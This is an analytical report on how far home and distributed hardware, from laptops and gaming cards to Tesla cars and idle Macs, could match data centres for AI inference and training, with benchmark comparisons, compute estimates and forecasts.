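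| Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

The spread is partly because developers can see some tests in advance but not others. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

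CAISI (2026) found a similar difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model was about two months behind the frontier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish and about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection. An informal comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 also found longer lags on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

This gap is more likely to come from developers training their models on questions similar to the public ones than from poor hosting. If so, the private tests are a better guide to new tasks. Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies, whose software may have faults, but CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

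Measuring the lag in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. CAISI places models on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460 ÷ 400)). It would solve 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

### Two years of MacBooks

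The lag doesn't show whether models run at home improve because of better weights or better hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) helps separate the two by following the most expensive MacBook Pro from May 2024 to May 2026, while its maximum memory stayed at 128 GB. For each of five dates, the article identifies the best open-weight model that would fit in that memory and produce at least five tokens per second.

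| Date | Model | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47 |

The March 2025 entry should have been Qwen 2.5 72B again, since it was still available and scored higher, but this doesn't affect the overall rise.

Memory bandwidth rose from 400 GB per second in the M3 Max to 614 in the M5 Max. Dividing a chip's bandwidth by the data a model reads per token gives the model's maximum speed on that chip. Llama 3 70B, the first model, reads about 40 GB per token at 4 bits per weight, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the last, reads at most 13 GB if all its active weights have 8 bits.

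| Chip | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| M3 Max (2023) | 10 points, 10 tokens/s | 47 points, 31 tokens/s |
| M5 Max (2026) | 10 points, 15 tokens/s | 47 points, 47 tokens/s |

Running the new model on the old laptop therefore gives the whole 37-point gain, while running the old model on the new chip makes it about 50 per cent faster without raising its score. A faster chip helps indirectly by letting a reasoning model do more reasoning in the same time, but the old chip was already fast enough for the new model.

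Better compression also contributed. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs 142 GB and wouldn't fit. An independent programmer reduced it to 81 GB by storing most of the experts' weights at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8 bits.

This compression causes some loss of accuracy, which the table doesn't show because Artificial Analysis tests uncompressed models on servers. The article estimates the loss at one to three points at 4 bits and slightly more for the 2-bit mixture. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 uncompressed and takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits, so it may be at least as good on a real laptop. It would also fit on a gaming card, so the laptop's extra memory brought little or no benefit in May 2026.

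Scores on the index depend on which questions the tests include, and twice the score doesn't mean twice the intelligence. The article nonetheless describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a 4.7-fold increase in intelligence, doubling every 10.7 months. Artificial Analysis replaced the tests twice in this period. The 2024 models scored much higher on the older, easier versions, so the same progress would have produced a smaller multiple on those tests.

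The claimed doubling every 10.7 months also can't continue for another year, because it would take the score from 47 to 47 × 2^(12 ÷ 10.7) ≈ 102 on an index with a maximum of 100. The article gives 75, which doesn't follow from its own rate. The scores support the simpler conclusion that the best model for this laptop could answer many more hard questions in 2026 than in 2024.

Hardware matters more for the cost of each answer. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, define

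intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power used

"Intelligence per Watt" reports that accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware 1.7. The models' factor reflects the rise in the share of questions answered correctly, from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent. Accuracy per unit of energy rose 18-fold because newer chips also finish sooner. Hardware contributed a factor of 5.9 to that increase, almost twice the models' contribution.

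### Where home-run models get their ability

Each of these lags measures how long developers take to publish a model that matches an earlier frontier model and, for home hardware, is small enough to fit. The calculation doesn't include the number of devices, so none of the lags measures the effect of distributed inference.

Those developers use data centres. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train gpt-oss-20b, which fits on one gaming card. That is slightly more compute than it took to train Covenant-72B over the internet. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about five times as much as Covenant-72B.

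INTELLECT-1, the earlier internet-trained model, scored 100.2 on the ECI in November 2024. Two weeks later, Microsoft released Phi-4, a model of similar size that scored 131.0. Phi-4 also had different training data and methods, but the gap shows that the good models available for home use at the time did not depend on training across scattered machines.

Epoch AI gives three reasons why models that run on home hardware stay close to the frontier. Developers have scaled up the training of open-weight models about as fast as that of closed ones, gaming GPUs have improved, and distillation works well. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, often including its written reasoning. The small model learns from worked examples it could not have produced itself, which costs far less than developing the same ability from scratch.

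DeepSeek's distilled models show how much a model can gain from training on a larger model's output. Qwen2.5 32B scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published a version trained on the output of its much larger R1 model. This version had the same number of weights but scored 41 on the index, and its score on GPQA Diamond was 62 per cent, up from 47. A later distilled model with 8 billion weights scored 42 on the index.

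Distillation isn't the only way to improve a small model. QwQ-32B, which went through extensive reinforcement learning, scored 48 in March 2025.

The teacher may also be a closed model, since anyone who can buy its answers can train on them. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, of distilling an Anthropic model. If the accusation is true, some open-weight models stay close to the frontier partly because they are trained on the answers of closed frontier models.

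A short lag is poor evidence that home computers could overtake data centres. Models that run on home hardware can improve as fast as frontier models while remaining a year behind, because much of the home models' improvement comes from the data centres that train frontier models. If frontier training slowed, the lag would probably shrink, but there would be fewer new abilities to pass on through distillation.

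### Sharing queries between home and cloud

Many everyday questions don't require a frontier model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions, each answered in a single reply. They counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion weights per token. Half of the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. The others came from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 subjects.

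The study's main result is that local models could handle 88.7 per cent of the questions. For the ChatGPT prompts, another AI model compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B and counted a win or a tie as a success. Qwen3-235B was then the leading open-weight model, so the comparison was not with the best closed model. The other questions had reference answers.

The 88.7 per cent figure also depends on always picking the best local model for each question, which would require knowing in advance which one will succeed. This resembles repeated attempts with a perfect verifier. If ten models guessed independently at random on MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options, at least one would be right 65 per cent of the time.

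With this kind of selection, the local models together beat the cloud models on three of the four sets of questions, including SuperGPQA, where they scored 77.0 per cent to the cloud models' 66.5 per cent. This is probably partly because there were far more local models to choose from.

Results for single models are a better guide to what a user would get. The best, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.4 per cent of questions on average, but at about 60 GB it needs an expensive laptop. Qwen3-8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, succeeded on 57.5 per cent, and Qwen3-4B on 49.6 per cent. These are large shares of everyday use, although the main results don't cover long conversations or agentic tasks.

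Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose a hybrid system in which a program called a router estimates whether a small model on the user's device can answer a question well enough, and sends the question to a large cloud model if not. In their simulation, this reduced energy, computing and cost by 60 to 80 per cent compared with sending everything to the cloud. A router that routed 80 per cent of questions correctly achieved about four fifths of the possible savings without making the answers worse.

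The comparison probably makes home devices look better than they are. The simulated cloud server handled 16 requests at a time, while a busy data centre can batch hundreds or thousands. Much of the saving also comes from using a smaller model for easy questions, which a cloud company can do as well. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same model on both kinds of hardware, the cloud chips had at least 1.4 times as much intelligence per watt as the home chips. The case for home devices is stronger where data centres can't get enough chips or electricity, or where people want to keep their questions private.

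In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues argue that the United States should adopt hybrid inference because its data centres are short of power. They add that moving routine questions to people's own devices would free data-centre capacity for training. Distributed inference could then speed up the development of frontier models, provided the companies that train them don't use the freed capacity to serve more customers.

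## Estimates and forecasts of the computing power that could be gathered

The amount of data-centre capacity that scattered devices could free, or the size of the model they could train, depends on how many devices a network can gather. Figures range from the tens of thousands of gaming cards that people rent out today to Elon Musk's figure of 100 gigawatts for parked cars. That is ten times the power of Epoch AI's hypothetical training run across 23 sites.

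### A hundred gigawatts of parked cars

On Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, Elon Musk imagined a future fleet of 100 million cars and added, "let's say they had at that point, I don't know, a kilowatt" of inference hardware each, which gave his figure of 100 GW (quoted in EVXL's *Tesla’s Parked Fleet as Global AI Network*, 2025). He had made the same calculation on an earlier call, according to Hawkins in *Elon Musk wants to turn Tesla’s fleet into AWS for AI*. Torque News describes the plan as using cars to train AI, but its quotes from Musk are only about inference.

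Tesla is a long way from 100 million cars. Tesla reported 1.81 million deliveries in 2023, and Alex's *Tesla’s Real Endgame* (2026) reports more than 480,000 in the second quarter of 2026. At that quarterly rate, building 100 million cars would take 52 years. At the three million a year that Musk hoped to reach by late 2027, it would take 33 years, and many of the first cars would be scrapped before the last were built.

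The kilowatt figure is also in doubt. Musk was talking about AI5, a coming Tesla chip that he thought might be more powerful than a car needs. Tesla has since decided to put AI5 in its Optimus robots and in data centres, and *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that the company expects mass production in the second quarter of 2027. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when asked in November 2026 when cars would get AI5, Musk replied, "Cars will remain at AI4". AI4 has about a tenth of AI5's computing power, and an AI4 computer probably draws much less than a kilowatt.

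Memory limits what the existing cars could run. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) reports that AI4 has 32 GB of memory, divided between two chips, and a bandwidth of about 384 GB per second. A dense model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, so AI4 could generate at most 384 ÷ 15 ≈ 26 tokens per second for one user, about a fifth of an RTX 5090's speed. Roughly four million older Teslas have a computer with an eighth of AI4's bandwidth, which would cut the speed to about three tokens per second even if the model fitted in memory. Tesla plans an upgrade with 64 GB for 2027, which could hold larger models but would not run them much faster, because it adds only about 10 per cent to the bandwidth.

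EVXL estimates that the average car is parked 95 per cent of the time. Many parked cars aren't plugged in, however, and drawing a kilowatt for ten hours would use 10 kWh of the battery's charge. Musk is right that the cars already have cooling and power conversion, but someone would still have to generate and pay for the electricity. If a car computed only while charging, for ten hours a night, the electricity would cost $2 a night at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is $730 a year per car, or $73 billion a year for 100 million cars.

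The home connection is the smallest obstacle, since a car that holds a whole model could download the 15 GB of weights in 20 minutes at 100 Mbps.

A rough estimate for today's fleet might be:

- Five million cars with AI4, at a generous 1 kW each: 5 GW
- Plugged in for ten hours a day: about 2 GW on average
- One owner in four takes part: about 0.5 GW

The number of cars assumes about three years of production at recent rates. The last two steps are guesses, but they would have to be very different for the estimate to come near 100 GW.

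### From cars to charging stations

In March 2026, Musk announced Digital Optimus, a joint project of Tesla and xAI to automate computer-based office work. A program on an AI4 chip processes the last five seconds of screen video, keyboard and mouse activity and selects the next action, while Grok directs it. Musk wrote that it works in every car with AI4, "so your car can do office work for you when not driving", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars*. Teslarati reported that he expected it to be ready around September 2026. This design fits the hardware better than the original idea because the car runs a small model for the frequent, routine steps, but it still depends on a large model in a data centre.

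In the same announcement, Musk said that Tesla would install millions of dedicated Digital Optimus units at its Supercharger stations, where it has about 7 GW of available power. Basenor's *Tesla's 'Megapod' Turns Superchargers Into AI Compute Nodes* reports that by the summer Tesla had applied for a trademark on the name Megapod, for a product Musk described as Digital Optimus in a giant box. A box at a charging station belongs to Tesla, has a permanent power supply and stays in place, so it avoids most of the difficulties with cars. But it is a small data centre rather than a use for idle hardware, and Tesla would have to buy every chip in it.

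Electrek (2026) doubts that Tesla can build a business on this. Tesla buys computing power and doesn't sell it. Its training cluster runs on Nvidia chips equivalent to about 67,000 H100s, and it cancelled Dojo, its in-house supercomputer, in August 2025. The evidence for either version of the plan still consists of announcements rather than measurements.

### Eight gigawatts of idle computers

Miahi estimates that Pluralis's software could reach about 3 GW of idle Nvidia gaming GPUs and 5 GW of idle Macs. He compares the total of 8 GW with some of the largest training data centres, such as xAI's Colossus at 2 GW.

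He doesn't show how he arrived at these numbers. His references include a 2018 news story about 100 million Macs in use, and 5 GW would be 50 watts for each of them. If the 5 GW figure comes from that story, it is flawed, because every Mac in 2018 had an Intel processor and Pluralis's software needs Apple's own chips. The 3 GW of gaming cards would be about five million RTX 5090s at full power, or a larger number of weaker cards.

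Both numbers cover existing hardware, whether or not its owners have agreed to take part. The rental network Salad has more than 60,000 gaming cards active each day, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if all of them were RTX 5090s running at their maximum of 575 watts, they would draw a total of 35 megawatts, or about 1 per cent of the 3 GW. Pluralis's own pretraining run used about 60 machines at a time.

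Pluralis also benefits from a high estimate, because its business and stated mission depend on idle hardware being a serious alternative to data centres. The 8 GW figure is best read as an upper limit on what a very successful network could recruit. Pluralis's interest doesn't make the figure wrong, and there are certainly many millions of idle Macs and gaming PCs.

### Why gigawatts are a poor measure

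Hardware that draws more power doesn't necessarily do more AI work. In the extreme case of Bitcoin, the network draws about 14 GW, more than Miahi's 8 GW, but it can't run or train a language model because its chips can only calculate hashes, the simple calculation that miners compete to perform. The 14 GW estimate uses a rate cited by Epoch AI of 943 billion billion hashes per second for the whole network. It assumes that all miners are as efficient as the company Epoch AI uses as its example, which uses 15 joules per trillion hashes.

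The output of chips that can run AI depends heavily on how many requests they process together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips produces about 400,000 tokens per second when it serves Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. This comparison assumes that the rack draws 130 kilowatts. An RTX 5090 serving one user produces at most 120 tokens per second from a dense 30-billion-weight model, which needs about the same arithmetic per token.

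| | Tokens per second | Power | Tokens per second from 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack of 72 GB200s, full batches | 400,000 | 130 kW | 3.1 billion |
| RTX 5090, one user | 120 | 575 W | 0.2 billion |
| RTX 5090, sixteen users (theoretical maximum) | 1,920 | 575 W | 3.3 billion |

So a gigawatt of gaming cards could produce a fifteenth as many tokens as a gigawatt of data-centre racks, or in theory slightly more. The theoretical figure ignores the time spent rereading each user's earlier tokens, while the rack's figure includes reading an 8,000-token prompt for every 1,000 tokens of output. The rack also runs a model with more than 30 times as many weights, which gives much better answers.

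Training also depends on the connections between devices. The 24 Macs that matched about four A100s in one office would have spent nearly all their time waiting for data if they had been in 24 homes. Idle hardware is available only until its owner comes back, whereas a data centre runs day and night.

### Folding@home, Bitcoin and the world's AI chips

Epoch AI compares possible networks by the size of the training run they could support, rather than by gigawatts. In December 2025, it used three reference points.

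Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, is the largest example of people donating computing power. At its peak it reached 2.43 billion billion operations per second, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers at the time combined. Kryś and colleagues put its size at 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and the GPUs did about 94 per cent of the work.

Bitcoin shows how much investment a network can attract by paying its participants. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's equipment at about $30 billion, based on a mining company's cost of $30 million for each billion billion hashes per second. The machines are useless for AI, but if their owners had spent the same amount on AI hardware, they could have built a gigawatt-scale site.

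The third reference point is the world's stock of AI chips, equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest single site had about 300,000, or less than 2 per cent of the total. Epoch AI gives no figure for a training run on the whole stock, so the first row of the table assumes 100 days at 30 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed.

| Reference point | Possible training run | Compared with Grok 4 |
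|---|---|---|
| Every AI chip in the world | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 80 times as large |
| AI hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 times as large |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | One twenty-fifth |

None of these figures is a forecast. The chips in the first row mostly belong to large companies, which have their own uses for them. Bitcoin mining equipment isn't idle home hardware either. The example company's costs include $750,000 per megawatt for buildings and electrical equipment, so it mines on industrial sites.

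Folding@home is the closest match to volunteers with home computers. Epoch AI's estimate of its computing power could be too high, because it assumes full speed for 100 days, and Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training differ greatly. The estimate could also be too low, because the project's GPUs averaged only about 8 trillion operations per second. If 280,000 people joined with modern cards that each performed 100 trillion, a 100-day run at 30 per cent efficiency would reach about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a seventh of the compute used to train Grok 4, without accounting for losses from slow connections.

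### When decentralised training would catch up

The largest decentralised training runs have grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. Frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. In December 2025, the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth as much computing as the frontier, so if both trends continued:

- The gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year
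- Time to close a 1,000-fold gap: ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a roughly 2,000-fold gap. If spreading the work over 10,000 nodes required six times as much computing, as Epoch AI extrapolates, matching frontier models' quality would take another 1.3 years.

The time needed to catch up is very sensitive to the growth rate. At tenfold a year, it would take ten years, and at fivefold it would never happen. The 20-fold rate also started from almost nothing, which makes it easier to sustain for a while. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, the two large runs reported in 2026, were no bigger than the largest that Epoch AI had already counted. Two runs are too few to show that growth has slowed, but a network that kept to the trend would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, about 20 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

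Epoch AI expects no catch-up this decade, mainly because it thinks the networks will run out of hardware to add. After five years at these rates, both kinds of run would use about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 500 times what a network with Bitcoin's budget could have done in 2025. Epoch AI thinks networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would allow training runs 50 to 5,000 times larger if the runs also lasted longer.

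Epoch AI says this leaves room for another three to six years of growth at the current rate. But at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. The correction strengthens its conclusion, because even under the most generous limit, decentralised training would stop growing at this pace around late 2028, still about 20 times behind the frontier.

Slower growth in frontier training could narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and frontier training can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. If frontier runs also grew only 2.5-fold a year, the gap would shrink to about threefold by late 2028. Better chips would also raise the limit on decentralised networks.

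Money is another obstacle. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading decentralised-training startups had raised about $145 million combined. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, over 5,000 times as much. Startups' forecasts have been too optimistic so far. Prime Intellect aimed to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but Covenant-72B, released the following March, performed about as well as a 2023 Meta model.

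The forecast matters for regulation because many proposals assume that governments can detect frontier training by monitoring a few large sites. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A network the size of Folding@home could in theory pass that threshold without any large site to inspect. Kryś and colleagues add that a network with no central operator would be hard to shut down.

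### Paying for idle gaming PCs

Hardware can be rented from its owners as well as volunteered. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 on two startups that want to pay people for the use of their gaming PCs. Evolving Edge, in Austin, was running an open test, and Far Labs, in Abu Dhabi, planned to launch within weeks. Both companies run small open-weight models in isolated software so that a customer's job can't reach the owner's files.

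Far Labs splits each model among several machines and claims a delay of 100 ms or less. If each token takes 100 ms, users would get about ten tokens per second. Evolving Edge distributes jobs with Ray, a program that data centres also use.

Tom's Hardware describes the pay as close to the minimum wage, which is $7.25 an hour at the federal level in the United States. An RTX 5090 can produce 432,000 tokens an hour for one user, so customers would have to pay about $17 per million tokens just to cover the owner's share. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.6, a much better model, at $4. If the card always processed sixteen requests at once without slowing down, the necessary price would fall to about $1.05.

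The owner's electricity costs about 12 cents an hour, so the card could be worth renting out for much less than the minimum wage. Whether the business works depends mostly on how fully the cards are used, and even a marketplace with plenty of customers would have to compete with data centres that are better at batching requests.

### A shortage of inference

If data centres couldn't keep up with demand, prices would rise and home hardware would become more attractive. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. These chips made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It used the same kind of calculation as the earlier one for a single GPU and adjusted the result to fit 111 real tests.

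| Length of prompt for every 1,000 tokens of output | Capacity with Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion tokens/s |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agent) | 6 billion tokens/s |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 0.5 billion tokens/s |

It estimated demand by applying the token use of staff at Meta and Apple to the 47 per cent of the world's 30 million software engineers who might use AI every day. This gave between 0.2 and 4 billion output tokens per second. Token use at Google, and across all providers, had been growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold.

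At these rates, the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples each year. Demand would exceed the capacity for typical coding agents in about five months at the top of Epoch AI's range, or about three years at the bottom. The higher estimate of demand was already eight times the capacity for long agent sessions. Epoch AI mentions that Anthropic had begun to reduce customers' quotas at peak hours.

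Supply has since grown faster than this for some uses. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, although the chips' raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. The demand figures are also weak, because they mix large and small models and because people would use fewer tokens if prices rose. A shortage is therefore likely if demand keeps growing roughly tenfold, but its timing is very uncertain.

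Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller and cheaper ones. Home hardware can run small models, so this is the best case for scattered devices, but they could add only a modest amount of capacity. If all of Salad's 60,000 cards were RTX 5090s handling sixteen requests each, they could produce at most 115 million tokens per second from a small model. At the rate in Epoch AI's May estimate, data centres add that much capacity for general use in less than two days. All 3 GW of Miahi's gaming cards could produce about 10 billion tokens per second, equivalent to four months of data-centre growth.

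Epoch AI expects the worst shortage to be in computing power for long agent sessions, where home devices are least useful because these sessions quickly fill a gaming card's memory. Devices that are already paid for can still be worth using for short questions and batch jobs, especially when data centres are full.

### Whether data-centre chips would move to training

A company short of computing power would be tempted to sell any capacity that home devices freed rather than use it for training. If they freed a tenth of its inference chips and demand was growing tenfold a year, new requests would fill those chips in about 17 days.

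However, companies do not use all their chips to serve customers. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs. A developer that reserves a fixed share of its chips for research might also reserve some of the chips that home devices free up.

The possible gain can be estimated from the share of computing that inference uses. The investment firm Activant Capital, in *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), puts it at about two thirds in 2026, up from one third in 2023. Suppose that home devices took over a tenth of that work and that developers used every freed chip for training and research:

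- Computing freed: 10% of 67% ≈ 7% of the total
- Increase for training and research: 7 ÷ 33 ≈ 20%
- Equivalent growth at fivefold a year: ln 1.2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.11 years, or six weeks

If home devices took over half of all inference, the computing available for training and research would double, which equals about five months of growth in frontier training. This gain would happen once, and frontier training would then grow at its previous rate unless the devices kept increasing their share. If home devices answered a tenth of all questions, they would free less than a tenth of the computing used for inference, because they would mostly take the easy ones.
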